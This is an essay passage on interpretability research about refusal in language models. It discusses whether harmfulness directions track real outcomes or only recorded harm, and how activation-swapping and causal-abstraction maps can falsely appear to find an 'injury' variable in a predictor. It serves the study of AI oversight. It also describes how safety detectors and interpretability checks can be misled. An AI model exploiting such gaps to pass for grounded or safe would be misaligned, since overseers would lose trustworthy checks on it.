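How harmful a request sounds does not always match the harm it leads to. A detector of harmful requests might flag a student who asks how a gas leak killed a village, though the student may be writing an essay. It might also pass a manager's request for a night-time venting schedule, because the request uses no alarming words, even though the vapour may injure people next door.

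A harm predicate is about outcomes, but Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used datasets of requests, so neither study shows whether a model has a variable for "someone gets hurt" that also covers unrecorded injuries. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction differs between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction stays similar. A harmfulness direction that designers extract from requests about weapons might therefore be poor at identifying harm from solvent vapour.

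Researchers could study outcomes with pairs of texts that make the same request but state different facts. Both texts in a pair would ask for the same venting schedule, but the building next door would be empty in one and full of sleeping workers in the other. Half the texts about injuries would say that a clerk recorded them, and the other half would say that nobody did. A harm variable learned from the recorded injuries should also detect the unrecorded ones. If it didn't, the model might still represent unrecorded injuries in another way, but a designer could not rely on that variable.

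### Why intervention shows more than decoding

A probe can show that a variable is readable but not that the model uses it, as in the dispute over the planetary networks. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests the two separately. It scores prompts along a harmfulness direction to see whether harm is decodable, then adds or removes that direction to see whether refusal changes. As its title suggests, a model can represent harm and still fail to act on it.

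*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested which information refusal depends on by copying parts of OLMo-3 7B's activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Copying more of the model's moral content had a growing effect on its moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. About three-quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral content. The result may not generalise, since refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depended on broader moral content and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear.

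A Predictor could likewise represent one thing while its answer about H depends on another. Suppose that in one case vapour burns a man's lungs and nobody records it, while in another nobody is hurt but a clerk enters an injury by mistake. A designer copies the supposed injury variable from the first case into the second. If the answer depends on injuries, the probability of a casualty should rise from near 0% to near 100%. If it depends on the register, the probability will already be high and will stay there. A probe might find a good injury variable whether the answer depends on injuries or on the register.

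Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change to the activations can disrupt a network in many ways. Researchers should compare the intervention with random changes of the same size and check that copying the injury variable does not alter answers about unrelated matters, such as the weather.

### Maps that can find almost anything

Copying a variable is easy if one direction in the activations represents it. Otherwise, researchers need a map that converts the activations into a set of variables, so that they can swap one and convert the result back. The usual framework is causal abstraction, which treats a network as carrying out a simpler algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers score a map by how often the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

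Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this framework becomes uninformative if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. Under their assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some map matches them perfectly. They assume, among other things, that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and can still lead to any output. Roughly, an unlimited map can then identify the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose new activations that produce that answer. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, the match can be perfect even if the network doesn't contain the variable.

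Their experiments show that this is also a practical problem. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The algorithm works out the recipient from the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained networks with random settings. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the match was close to perfect only after full training.

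The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. In another task, even the flexible maps stayed near 50% for one of the algorithms. But a designer who searched a Predictor for "injury" with a flexible enough map might succeed even if the Predictor didn't use that variable, and could then mistake the success for grounding.

Designers can guard against this by choosing a simple map before the search and running the same search on an untrained network. They can fit the map on familiar injuries, then test it on pairs in which the injury and the record don't match. They should also search for "registered injury" with the same kind of map and compare how well injury and registered injury predict how a swap changes the answer about H. If both predict it equally well, the search has not shown which one H refers to.

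Networks may encode some concepts in ways that no linear map can recover, so a failed search restricted to linear maps would not prove that a Predictor has no variable for injuries. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Until somebody finds one, a designer who can't locate the variable will have to rely on the Predictor's answers to cases like the farmer's hand.
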